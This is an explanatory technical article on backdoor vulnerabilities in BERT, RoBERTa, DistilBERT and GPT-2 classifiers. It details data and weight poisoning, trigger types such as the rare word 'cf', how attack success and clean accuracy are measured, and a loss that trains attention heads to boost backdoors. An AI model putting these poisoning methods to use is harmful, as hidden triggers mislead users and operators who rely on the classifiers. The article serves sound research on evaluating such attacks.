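# Backdoor vulnerability in BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and GPT-2

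## The four models and how a backdoor gets into them

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) built a sentiment classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative but labels any review containing the meaningless string "cf" as positive. One of their test sentences complains of a lifeless film about "the most heinous man who ever lived", and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being positive. Inserting "cf" before "lifeless" raised that probability to 100%. On reviews without the trigger, their two attack methods left accuracy at 92.3% and 93.1%, compared with 92.9% for an untouched classifier, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

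That classifier was built on BERT, which Google researchers released in October 2018. BERT is a transformer, a neural network that represents each piece of a text as a vector and repeatedly updates these vectors using one another. The researchers pre-trained it on a large body of text, and anyone can then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task. RoBERTa, DistilBERT and GPT-2 followed in 2019. They are similar enough to BERT that the same attack might work on all four, but they differ in several details that could make it fail.

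All four are small and old by the standards of 2026, and cost is a large part of why backdoor researchers have kept using them. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, put the time needed to replicate their fine-tuning results at a few hours on a graphics processor, and a backdoor study needs a great many runs. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, tested four attacks with four ways of choosing which examples to poison, on three datasets and four kinds of model, which already makes 192 combinations. The weights are public, so a researcher can look inside the model, and there are years of published attacks to compare against. The models also remain in use. Kirci and Gursoy describe BERT and its variants as common choices for text classification, and Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card, on the company's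 site for sharing models, showed about 10.1 million downloads in a month as of June 2026. (A download counter cannot separate research from production or automated testing, so that figure is only weak evidence of deployment.)

### One sentence through BERT

Suppose the input is "a cf lifeless movie". The tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. It also adds a special classification token before the text and a separator after it.

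Each number then selects an embedding row, the vector that the model stores for that token. In BERT, this vector has 768 values, and the model adds one vector for the token's position and another for which of two input segments it belongs to. No information has passed between the words yet, so "lifeless" has the same embedding row whether or not "cf" comes before it.

The vectors now go through twelve layers, each with an attention step and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step. Attention moves information between positions. From each position's vector, the layer computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying the vector by three learned matrices. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all positions gives the matrices Q, K and V, and the calculation is

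$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^T$ scores every query against every key. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the multiplication by V gives each position a weighted average of the values. A head is one copy of this calculation with its own learned matrices. BERT has twelve heads in each layer, each working with vectors of length 64, and the layer joins their outputs back into a vector of 768.

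"cf" can affect other positions only through attention, and a backdoor can visibly change the attention weights. In *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) measured these weights in a backdoored BERT sentiment classifier. In the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention (one or two of BERT's 144), the average weight on the trigger was 0.89, compared with 0.21 in a clean model. Most heads showed a smaller difference, and a high weight does not by itself prove that the head causes the wrong label.

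The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function and shrinks the result back to 768. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the existing vector, so an early layer's output can persist to the final layer.

After the last layer, the classifier multiplies the vector at the classification token by a small matrix with one row per label, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities. This matrix is the only part that fine-tuning adds, although fine-tuning also adjusts all the older parameters. For "cf" to flip the label, its influence has to travel from its own position to the classification token.

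### Where the models differ

The table lists the base version of each encoder and the smallest GPT-2. All four use vectors of 768 numbers and twelve attention heads per layer.

| Model | Layers | Parameters | Tokenizer and vocabulary size | Direction of attention | Pre-training objective | Classifier reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12 | 110M | WordPiece, about 30,000 | Both | Masked words, next sentence | First token |
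| RoBERTa | 12 | 125M | Byte-level BPE, 50,265 | Both | Masked words | First token |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 66M | WordPiece, 30,522 | Both | Imitating BERT, masked words | First token |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 124M | Byte-level BPE, 50,257 | Left only | Next token | Last token that is not padding |

The smallest GPT-2 is often listed with 117 million parameters, the count Radford, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. OpenAI later said that count was an error and corrected it to 124 million.

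BERT was pre-trained on two tasks. In the masked-word task, the model had to predict the original tokens at a random 15% of positions, most of them hidden, from the context on both sides. In the next-sentence task, it had to tell whether one passage followed another or came from elsewhere in the corpus.

RoBERTa is essentially BERT with better training. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's architecture, dropped the next-sentence exercise and chose new words to mask each time a text came up in training. They also increased the training text from 16GB to more than 160GB. Only the new tokenizer changed the model's size. They estimated that its larger vocabulary added about 15 million parameters to the base model. This is consistent with the vocabulary of 50,265 given in Hugging Face's *RoBERTa* documentation, since roughly 20,000 extra rows of 768 numbers come to 15 million.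 The addition accounts for the total of 125 million in *RoBERTa*'s row of the table. *IIITT@LT-EDI-EACL2021-Hope Speech Detection* (2021), a paper from a text-classification competition, gives the same total.

A model's tokenizer determines which tokens make up a backdoor trigger. WordPiece, the tokenizer of BERT and DistilBERT, has an "unknown" token for characters it cannot represent. RoBERTa and GPT-2 use byte-level BPE (byte-pair encoding), which starts from the 256 possible values of a byte and merges frequent sequences into longer tokens, so it can encode any text without an "unknown" token. It also includes a leading space in the token. In Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, for example, "Hello" is token 15496 at the start of a text and token 18435 after a space. One trigger word can therefore correspond to two different embedding rows, depending on where the attacker puts it. This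 complicates Embedding Poisoning, an attack that changes only the trigger word's embedding row. Byte-level BPE also distinguishes "CF" from "cf", while the uncased versions of BERT and DistilBERT convert all text to lower case first, which makes them the same trigger.

BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT are encoders, in which every position can draw on every other, whereas GPT-2 is a decoder trained to predict the next token, so each position draws only on itself and the positions to its left. Its first token therefore receives no information from a trigger later in the text, and a classifier has to read the last token. This can go wrong when texts of different lengths are processed in a batch, because software pads the shorter ones with filler. According to Hugging Face, its GPT-2 classifier finds the last real token only if a padding token has been defined, and the default settings don't define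 one. Without it, the classifier reads the token in the final position, which may be filler in a padded text.

Comparing BERT with GPT-2 does not isolate the effect of attention direction. The smallest GPT-2 has about the same dimensions as BERT, but it also differs in tokenizer, training text and objective, and any of these might affect a backdoor. The original GPT would be a better comparison, since Devlin and colleagues deliberately gave BERT the same size and described the two architectures as nearly identical apart from which positions a token may attend to.

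DistilBERT is derived directly from BERT. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, made it by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". They built a six-layer student, initialized it with every second layer of BERT, and trained it on three losses at once. The first measured how closely the student matched the teacher's full set of predicted probabilities, the second was the masked-word objective, and the third measured how well the student's internal vectors aligned with the teacher's. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. Starting from random weights instead of the copied layers lowered that score by 3.69 points. BERT and DistilBERT are therefore not independent cases, and if they respond to an attack in the same way, the shared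 weights may be the reason.

Halving the layers also left DistilBERT with a larger share of its parameters in the embedding table. Each layer has about 7 million parameters, two thirds of them in the MLP, so removing six layers cut about 42 million. The embedding table stayed at about 23 million, which is a fifth of BERT's parameters and more than a third of DistilBERT's.

### Poisoned data and poisoned weights

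An attacker who has access to the victim's training data, but not the model, can plant a backdoor by data poisoning. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the training examples, and the victim then trains the model as usual. The share of examples that are poisoned is called the poison rate. Kirci and Gursoy's version of SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, has 6,920 training examples, so a poison rate of 1% means 69 poisoned examples.

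Data poisoning can be dirty-label or clean-label, depending on whether the attacker changes the labels. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples from other classes and relabels them with the target label, the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to every triggered input. For example, the attacker might add "cf" to a scathing review and label it "positive". In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, such as glowing reviews, and keeps their correct labels.

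Clean-label poisoning is harder to notice, because the poisoned examples have correct labels, but it is also harder to make work. The usual explanation, which Kirci and Gursoy set out, is that the model can classify these examples correctly without using the trigger. If a glowing review is marked positive, the praise already predicts the label, so training does little to connect "cf" with it, whereas in a scathing review marked positive, only the trigger predicts the label. Lyu and colleagues emphasise a different difficulty, fitting a trigger into a text without distorting its meaning. That may well make poisoned examples harder to write, but it does not explain why the same trigger, inserted in the same way, works less well with clean labels. The first explanation does, and it has some experimental support. Kirci and Gursoy found that attacks succeeded more often when they put the trigger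 into target-class examples that were hard for a classifier to recognise, where the text predicts the label poorly, than when they chose examples at random.

The size of the target class also limits the poison rate of a clean-label attack, because the rate is a share of the whole training set but the attack can poison only examples from that class. With two classes of equal size, a 10% rate poisons a fifth of the target class, and the rate cannot exceed 50%.

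Weight poisoning takes another route: the attacker changes the model's parameters before the victim receives it. Kurita and colleagues imagined someone offering a mirror of a well-known model, or a version supposedly specialised for some field. The victim downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on clean data. In their notation the attacker looks for parameters

$$\theta_P=\arg\min_{\theta}\; L_P(\mathrm{FT}(\theta))$$

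where FT stands for the victim's fine-tuning and $L_P$ is low when the resulting model assigns triggered inputs to the target label. The difficulty is that FT lies outside the attacker's control and may overwrite the backdoor, though several attacks survive it. Rare triggers help here. A word that hardly ever occurs in the victim's data gets almost no updates during fine-tuning, so its embedding row stays much as the attacker left it.

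The two routes differ in whether the victim receives altered examples (data poisoning) or an altered model (weight poisoning). They can overlap, since an attacker may produce the poisoned weights by training on poisoned data, as Kurita and colleagues did with triggers in half of the examples.

### Measuring a backdoor

Two figures describe the result. Clean accuracy (CACC) is ordinary accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. For a model $M$ and a test set $D_{\text{test}}$ of texts $x$ with true labels $y$,

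$$\mathrm{CACC}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{test}}}\mathbb{1}[M(x)=y]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate (ASR) uses only the test inputs whose true label is not the target. Call this set $D_{\text{bd}}$, and let $g$ be the operation that adds the trigger:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{bd}}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{bd}}}\mathbb{1}[M(g(x))=y_{\text{target}}]$$

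The restriction to other classes matters because a classifier with no backdoor could otherwise score about 50% on a balanced test set by labelling the positive reviews correctly. Even with the restriction, any classifier that sometimes mistakes a negative review for a positive one will score above zero. Kurita and colleagues, who call the measure the label flip rate, got 4.2% from a clean sentiment classifier.

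Neither the flip rate nor the score on clean data means much alone. On a spam-detection task, one attack that Kurita and colleagues tested reached a flip rate of 97.1%, but the model's macro F1 on clean emails (its performance averaged over the classes) fell from 99.0 to 41.0. The owner would notice that the model was broken.

### The triggers

Four types of trigger recur in experiments on these models, two of them under more than one name.

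- A rare word: BadNets and WordInj insert a short string such as "cf" or "tq" that hardly ever occurs in normal text.
- A fixed sentence: AddSent and InsertSent add the same innocuous sentence each time, for example "I watched this movie".
- A text style: StyleBkd uses a paraphrasing model to rewrite the whole input in a recognisable manner, such as that of the Bible or Shakespeare.
- A sentence structure: SynBkd paraphrases the input to fit a fixed grammatical template, for instance a subordinate clause, a comma and then the main clause.

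Word and sentence triggers are particular inserted tokens, which an attention head can attend to. If the trigger is a single word, an attacker can also target it through its embedding row. Style and syntax triggers have no token of their own, so the model has to recognise them from a pattern spread over the whole input, and the same pattern can occur in text that nobody has tampered with.

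## Setting up a fair comparison between architectures

When the same attack succeeds on one model and fails on another, the architecture is only one possible reason. The models also differ in tokenizer, casing, pre-training data and size, and a training recipe that works well for one may not work well for another.

### What changes along with the architecture

Papers use the name "BERT" for both the cased and uncased versions, so differences in casing are easy to overlook. Kirci and Gursoy fine-tuned the cased BERT and DistilBERT, whereas Lyu and colleagues used the uncased ones. RoBERTa and GPT-2 always distinguish capitals, so a gap between BERT and RoBERTa in Lyu and colleagues' study could come partly from casing. Running both cased and uncased BERT is an easy way to find out how much it matters.

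Of the four models, only DistilBERT differs much in size. Pre-training data is harder to control. RoBERTa was pre-trained on about ten times as much text as BERT, and GPT-2 on a different collection. A string like "cf" may be rarer in one model's data than in another's, in which case its embedding row starts out less well trained.

A fair comparison also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, tried rates from $1\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ for the large version of BERT but no higher than $3\times10^{-5}$ for the large version of RoBERTa. The best rate also depends on the data. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, tested four rates for BERT and chose $1\times10^{-5}$ for SST-2 but $5\times10^{-5}$ for a set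 of paired questions.

Kirci and Gursoy used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ for all three encoders. Using the same rate for every model favours whichever one it suits best. It is safer to tune each model on clean data, judging only by clean accuracy, and to fix the settings before any poisoning.

### What each pair can isolate

| Pair | Roughly the same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and DistilBERT | Tokenizer, width, direction of attention | Depth, distillation |
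| BERT and RoBERTa | Layer design, depth, width, direction of attention | Tokenizer, pre-training, sometimes casing |
| RoBERTa and GPT-2 | Tokenizer type, depth, width | Direction of attention, pre-training, token the classifier reads |

No two of these models differ in only one respect, but comparing several pairs can help narrow down the cause of a difference. Suppose a rare-word attack works on BERT but barely works on RoBERTa. If it also barely works on GPT-2, the tokenizer is a possible cause, because RoBERTa and GPT-2 both use byte-level BPE but differ in many other ways. If it works well on GPT-2, byte-level BPE cannot be the whole explanation, and RoBERTa's pre-training or fine-tuning run is worth examining.

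This narrows the possible explanations but does not identify the cause. To test the tokenizer's effect directly, an experimenter would keep the model fixed and compare triggers that the tokenizer splits into different numbers of tokens. To test the effect of depth, they would use a six-layer BERT trained without a teacher model.

### Poison rate

High poison rates hide differences between models. In 2023, Lyu and colleagues poisoned SST-2 at a rate of 90% and attacked all four models. With dirty labels, the rare-word, sentence, style and syntax triggers reached an ASR of 1.000 on every model, while CACC fell to about 0.50. Most clean-label results were similar. The clearest exceptions were the style attacks on BERT and DistilBERT, with ASRs of 0.841 and 0.861 and a CACC of about 0.70. Embedding Poisoning kept CACC above 0.90 because it changes only the trigger word's embedding.

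The 90% cannot be a share of the whole training set. *Distilling BERT for low complexity network training* (2021) describes the two classes of SST-2 as evenly distributed, which caps the rate at 50%. Presumably the attacks poisoned all or nearly all of the class they drew on, and then the two label settings teach opposite things:

- With dirty labels, almost every training example ends up with the target label, so a model can fit the data by always predicting it.
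- With clean labels, almost every target-class example carries the trigger, so a model can fit the data by predicting the target when the trigger is present and the other class when it isn't.

Both models have an ASR of 1.0 and a CACC of 0.5, although the trigger has no effect on the first model's predictions and completely determines the second's. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would distinguish them.

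ASR can also saturate at low poisoning rates. With a dirty-label rare word, Lyu and colleagues got an ASR of at least 0.993 on all three encoders at 1%, which leaves almost no room for the models to differ. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) used 0.3% for dirty-label attacks and 3% for clean-label ones. The range of rates that can reveal a difference also depends on the dataset. When Kirci and Gursoy raised the rate of a clean-label style attack from 0.5% to 10%, ASR on IMDB, a set of long film reviews, was close to 1 once the rate reached 1% or 2%. On HateSpeech, a set of forum sentences, ASR rose from 0 to only 0.6 over the full range. Measuring ASR at several rates therefore gives much better evidence than measuring it at one.

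Poisoning rates from different papers may not be comparable. Yang and colleagues poisoned 50% of the examples outside the target class, which is about a quarter of a balanced dataset. SST-2 also comes in two sizes. The version in *Distilling BERT for low complexity network training* has 67,350 training examples, nearly ten times as many as Kirci and Gursoy's, so the same 1% rate poisons nearly ten times as many sentences.

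### Labels and triggers

A fair comparison uses the same label setting for every model, because dirty-label and clean-label attacks at the same poisoning rate differ in difficulty and possibly in mechanism. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal vectors into separate features, and found systematic differences between the two kinds of backdoor in large language models. A ranking of models under one setting may therefore not hold under the other.

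All models should also receive the same poisoned text. For style and syntax triggers, this means paraphrasing the data once and reusing the result. For word triggers, it means keeping the word's position and capitalization the same. Researchers should also record how many tokens each tokenizer splits the word into.

Paraphrasing can also change what a sentence means. Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, had people judge whether poisoned SST-2 sentences still deserved their original labels. The scores were 0.80 for the style attack and 0.62 for the syntax attack. If a paraphrase turns a complaint into praise, a model that labels it positive is right, but its prediction still counts as a successful attack in the ASR.

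### Seeds and stopping points

Fine-tuning is partly random, mainly in the classifier's starting values and the order of the examples, and a random seed fixes both. Lyu and colleagues averaged results over three seeds, and *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* averaged over five. Gupta and colleagues also reported the spread in ASR. For BERT at a 1% rate, it was 1.3 to 2.1 points on SST-2 but reached 6.4 points for one attack on HateSpeech.

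The result also depends on which checkpoint (saved copy of the model) is tested. Gupta and colleagues kept the one with the best clean accuracy, as a victim would. When Yang and colleagues ran earlier attacks as baselines, they kept the one with the highest ASR among those that lost no more than a point of clean accuracy. The second rule gives a higher ASR for the same attack.

Epochs, or passes through the training data, are a poor measure of training length when batch sizes differ. Kirci and Gursoy used a batch size of 8, and Lyu and colleagues used 64 for SST-2, so with equal data an epoch in the first study contains eight times as many updates.

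### The unpoisoned model

The ASR of a clean model is the baseline for any attack. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, measured it by running triggered test sets through models trained only on clean data. On SST-2, clean BERT's ASR was 8.92% with a rare-word trigger, 25.46% with a syntax trigger, and between 79% and 85% across four style triggers. On HateSpeech, rewriting sentences in the style of song lyrics gave an ASR of 90.75% on clean BERT and 90.93% on poisoned BERT, so poisoning added only 0.18 percentage points.

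Such baselines do not transfer between studies, so each study needs its own for each model and trigger. With a Bible-style trigger on SST-2, Gupta and colleagues' poisoned BERT reached a rate of only 17.0%, while Shen and colleagues' clean BERT reached 79.98%. Training on poisoned data is unlikely to have lowered the rate by that much, so the two test sets must differ, perhaps in the paraphrasing or the choice of target.

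Shen and colleagues proposed reporting the absolute difference between the clean and poisoned models' rates, called the attack success rate difference (ASRD). Subtracting the rates is sound, but taking the absolute value is risky. If a clean model scores 0.09 and a poisoned one scores 0, the ASRD is 0.09, and the attack appears slightly effective even though the poisoned model never gave the target label.

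### Runs that never learned the task

The main mistake to avoid in comparing architectures is treating a failed training run as resistance to the backdoor. A poisoned model that never gives the target label has usually failed to train. Kirci and Gursoy's tables contain many such results, which make RoBERTa look nearly immune if it is judged by ASR alone. On HateSpeech, 11 of RoBERTa's 16 entries show an ASR of 0.000 and a CACC of exactly 0.860. RoBERTa also has one entry on SST-2 with an ASR of 0.000 and a CACC of 0.499, and one on IMDB with an ASR of 0.000 and a CACC of 0.500. BERT shows the pattern twice, both times on HateSpeech with randomly chosen examples, once for the sentence trigger and once for the style trigger.

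The class balance suggests instead that the models scored 0.860 by labelling every sentence "clean". de Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, counted 8,537 sentences without hate speech and 1,119 with it, so a model that always answers "clean" would be right about 88% of the time. A score of 0.860 on Kirci and Gursoy's test set means 1,720 of 2,000 sentences correct, which is slightly below the share of clean sentences in the full collection. But 13 entries, from two models and four kinds of trigger, would be unlikely to agree to three decimals unless the models were all getting the same 1,720 sentences right. On SST-2 and IMDB, where the classes are equal, always choosing one class gives about 0.50.

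The zeros are suspicious because ordinary mistakes give even a model without a backdoor an ASR above zero. A broken model that labels everything "clean" gets an ASR of exactly zero if the target is "hateful", which looks like perfect resistance. Gupta and colleagues made "clean" the target on HateSpeech, where the same model would score 1.000 and appear to show a perfect attack.

Two other entries need separate explanations. One RoBERTa result on HateSpeech combines an ASR of 1.000 with a CACC of 0.860. This model cannot be predicting the same label for every input, since always predicting "hateful" would give a CACC of 0.140. It probably learned only the trigger. DistilBERT has an ASR of 0.000 for one way of choosing which examples to poison, while the other three ways gave an ASR of 0.990 or more. The model with the zero did learn the task, since its CACC was 0.889, so either the backdoor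 failed or the zero is a misprint.

Mosbach and colleagues studied why fine-tuning fails, counting a run as failed if it ended up no more accurate than always choosing the most common class. On RTE, a small set of sentence pairs, that baseline is 53%. With the standard recipe, 25 runs of BERT-large on RTE averaged 50.9% accuracy, and the best reached 67.5%. In a failed run, the gradients, which determine how each parameter changes, nearly vanished in the lower layers, so most of the network stopped learning. RoBERTa-large behaved the same way.

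To fix this, they trained for 20 epochs instead of 3 and turned on bias correction, which makes the Adam optimizer's first steps smaller. The average rose to 67.3%, and the standard deviation fell from 4.5 to 2.7 points.

Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability in the base version of BERT, so their work does not fully explain failures in base models. The learning rate is still the most likely cause in Kirci and Gursoy's runs, because it was higher than any that Mosbach and colleagues tried on RoBERTa. Unpoisoned RoBERTa reached an accuracy of 0.905 on HateSpeech, so if the same settings applied, they were probably borderline for stable training. Repeating the runs at $1\times10^{-5}$ or $2\times10^{-5}$ would test whether the learning rate caused the failures.

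The training loss shows early on that a run is failing. In the failed runs, it stayed near $\ln 2$, or 0.69, the loss from giving both classes equal probability. With an 86/14 class split, a model can reach about 0.40 while ignoring its input, so a loss stuck near 0.40 indicates failure.

Failed runs should be repeated or left out, but the test for failure must not involve ASR, or the experimenter would be selecting on the result. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) uses a practical rule that discards runs scoring close to or below the accuracy of always predicting the most common class, measured on held-out training data, and averages five successful runs. A paper that discards runs should also report how many, because readers should know if training often fails.

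The comparison should exclude two more of Kirci and Gursoy's entries because they look like a copying error. For the syntax trigger with random selection, the HateSpeech ASRs are identical to those for SST-2, at 0.363 for BERT and 0.243 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's CACC is also 0.921 on both datasets, which is higher than the unpoisoned model's accuracy on HateSpeech.

Excluding the failed and repeated entries narrows the gap between BERT and RoBERTa. Over all twelve random-selection entries, the mean ASR is 0.42 for BERT and 0.19 for RoBERTa. Over the seven combinations of dataset and attack that remain, the means are 0.42 and 0.29.

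### Is 0.218 really higher than 0.174?

At a 1% poison rate on SST-2, Lyu and colleagues' clean-label rare-word attack had an ASR of 0.218 on BERT and 0.174 on RoBERTa. The usual SST-2 test set has 1,821 sentences, so about 910 lie outside the target class. The standard error of the difference from the sampling of test sentences alone is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.218\times0.782}{910}+\frac{0.174\times0.826}{910}}\approx0.019$$

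The gap of 0.044 is about 2.4 times this, which would normally count as a real difference between these two sets of trained models. A difference between the architectures also has to survive retraining. If ASR varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, close to what Gupta and colleagues saw on SST-2, averaging three seeds per model brings the total standard error to about 0.025. The gap is then only 1.8 standard errors, and it could easily be chance. (Both models see the same test sentences, so a sentence-by-sentence comparison would be more precise, but it needs the individual predictions.)

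Some published ASRs were probably measured on fewer sentences. In Kirci and Gursoy's tables for the three encoders, 107 of the 108 ASRs for sentence, style and syntax triggers have 0, 3 or 7 as their third decimal, as fractions of 300 do. Only about 32 would fit this pattern by chance. The tests probably used 300 sentences, or three runs on 100 each. With 300 sentences, the difference between two ASRs near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04.

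The next step is to correct for the clean model. Suppose a share $b$ of triggered inputs would go to the target label anyway, and the backdoor flips a share $e$ of the rest. Then $\mathrm{ASR}=b+(1-b)e$, and so

$$e=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-b}{1-b}$$

With $b=0.09$, close to Shen and colleagues' rate for clean BERT and a rare word, the 0.218 becomes $0.128/0.91$, or about 0.14. The backdoor therefore changed the label of roughly one in seven sentences whose label would not otherwise have changed.

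Each model needs its own baseline. If RoBERTa's baseline were also 0.09, correcting for it would reduce the model's 0.174 to 0.09, and the gap would be about 0.05. If the baseline were 0.06, which is plausible for a more accurate classifier, the corrected value would be 0.12 and the gap would shrink to 0.02.

Dividing by $1-b$ matters most when the baseline is high. For the Bible style on SST-2, the attack success rate on Shen and colleagues' BERT rose from 79.98% for the clean model to 94.70% for the backdoored one. The ASRD of 14.7 points understates the backdoor's effect, because only about 20 points were available and it gained 74% of them. The corrected figure is also less certain, because it depends on the small share of sentences that the clean model still classified correctly.

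### A checklist for published comparisons

- Compare CACC with the share of the commonest class. If they match, the model probably never learned the task, whatever its ASR.
- Be suspicious of ASRs of exactly 0 or 1, and of the same CACC appearing under different attacks.
- Find the target label, and whether the poison rate is a share of the whole training set or of one class.
- Discount comparisons in which every model scores close to 1.
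- Look for the ASR of each unpoisoned model on the same triggered sentences.
- Check the number of seeds and test sentences before trusting a gap of a few points.
- Check which version of each model the study used, and whether its learning rate suited all of them.

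## Poisoned training data on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT

All three encoders learn a backdoor almost perfectly when the attack uses dirty labels and the trigger is an inserted word or sentence. In 2023, Lyu and colleagues put a rare word into 1% of the SST-2 training examples and reached an ASR of 0.999 on BERT, 0.999 on RoBERTa and 0.993 on DistilBERT. With the sentence "I watched this 3D movie last weekend" as the trigger, the ASRs were 0.998, 0.995 and 1.000.

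Style and syntax triggers worked less well at that rate, even with dirty labels. The syntax trigger had an ASR of about 0.6 on every model. The Bible style trigger had an ASR of 0.926 on RoBERTa, 0.609 on BERT and 0.566 on DistilBERT.

### Clean labels at a 1% poison rate

The models differ more under clean-label attacks, but their ranking depends on the task and the trigger. Lyu and colleagues ran these attacks on SST-2, on toxic language detection in HSOL, a collection of tweets, and on AG News, where the task is to sort news items into four topics. Besides the four usual triggers, they tested TrojanLM, which uses a language model to write a sentence that fits the text and contains chosen words, here "Alice" and "Bob". Each ASR in the table is an average over three seeds.

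| Task | Trigger | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Rare word | 0.218 | 0.174 | 0.166 |
| SST-2 | Fixed sentence | 0.576 | 0.272 | 0.702 |
| SST-2 | Generated sentence | 0.606 | 0.487 | 0.565 |
| SST-2 | Bible style | 0.384 | 0.366 | 0.339 |
| SST-2 | Syntax | 0.361 | 0.373 | 0.393 |
| HSOL | Rare word | 0.124 | 0.328 | 0.133 |
| HSOL | Fixed sentence | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.101 |
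| HSOL | Generated sentence | 0.405 | 0.381 | 0.384 |
| HSOL | Bible style | 0.393 | 0.415 | 0.308 |
| HSOL | Syntax | 0.586 | 0.536 | 0.685 |
| AG News | Rare word | 0.868 | 0.923 | 0.717 |
| AG News | Fixed sentence | 0.594 | 0.749 | 0.915 |
| AG News | Generated sentence | 0.777 | 0.668 | 0.717 |
| AG News | Bible style | 0.141 | 0.584 | 0.169 |
| AG News | Syntax | 0.821 | 0.994 | 0.492 |

RoBERTa has the highest ASR in six of the fifteen rows, BERT in five and DistilBERT in four. RoBERTa is the most resistant on SST-2, with an average ASR of 0.33 against 0.43 for each of the other two, but the most vulnerable on AG News, where it averages 0.78 against 0.64 for BERT and 0.60 for DistilBERT.

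Not every row supports a ranking of the models. On SST-2, their ASRs differ by no more than about 0.05 for the rare-word, style and syntax triggers, which could be due to chance differences between seeds and test sentences. The fixed-sentence trigger is the clear exception, since its ASR on DistilBERT is more than twice that on RoBERTa. On AG News, the gaps for the style and syntax triggers are also far too large to be due to chance differences of this kind.

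Some of the low ASRs may not be due to a backdoor. The ASR of 0.10 to 0.12 for the fixed sentence on HSOL could be mostly ordinary classification errors. The syntax results on SST-2 also look weaker because Shen and colleagues' clean BERT already gave the target label to about a quarter of such paraphrases.

AG News is easier to poison than SST-2 at a nominal 1% rate, for reasons that have little to do with the models. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) gives the size of AG News as 120,000 training examples, so a 1% rate poisons 1,200. With four equal classes, those 1,200 make up 4% of the target class, whereas a 1% rate on SST-2 poisons only 2% of the target class. This helps to explain why the rare word's ASR on BERT rises from 0.218 on SST-2 to 0.868 on AG News. It doesn't explain why RoBERTa moves from last place to first, because all three models received the same share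 of poisoned examples.

### Training the attention heads directly

A low clean-label ASR could mean that a model has trouble representing the backdoor, or only that ordinary training gives it little reason to learn one. Lyu and colleagues supplied evidence on this by changing the training. They added an attention-enhancing loss, which they named Trojan Attention Loss. In each layer, they chose $H$ attention heads at random and rewarded them for attending to the trigger in poisoned examples:

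$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tal}}=-\frac{1}{|\tilde{D}|}\sum_{\tilde{x}\in\tilde{D}}\left(\frac{1}{nH}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A^{(h)}_{i,t}(\tilde{x})\right)$$

Here $\tilde{D}$ is the set of poisoned examples, $n$ is the number of tokens in the example $\tilde{x}$, and $t$ is the position of the trigger. $A^{(h)}_{i,t}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to the trigger in head $h$. For a trigger of several tokens, they added up the weights. The weights from any one position sum to 1, so the loss is 0 if the chosen heads ignore the trigger and −1 if they attend to nothing else. The full training objective adds this term to the usual classification losses on clean and poisoned examples:

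$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{poisoned}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{tal}}$$

Here the attacker has to run the training as well as poison the data. The results therefore suggest what the models can learn, which may be much more than they would learn from poisoned data alone.

For clean-label attacks on SST-2, still at a 1% poison rate, the loss changed the ASR as follows:

| Trigger | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
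|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.218 → 1.000 | 0.174 → 0.999 | 0.166 → 1.000 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.576 → 1.000 | 0.272 → 0.972 | 0.702 → 1.000 |
| Generated sentence | 0.606 → 0.996 | 0.487 → 0.902 | 0.565 → 0.861 |
| Bible style | 0.384 → 0.491 | 0.366 → 0.748 | 0.339 → 0.522 |
| Syntax | 0.361 → 0.439 | 0.373 → 0.411 | 0.393 → 0.411 |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.3 points. On HSOL and AG News, the loss function also raised the ASR of the rare word and the fixed sentence to at least 0.953 on every model. RoBERTa still had the lowest ASR of the three models for both triggers on all three tasks, but never by more than 0.05.

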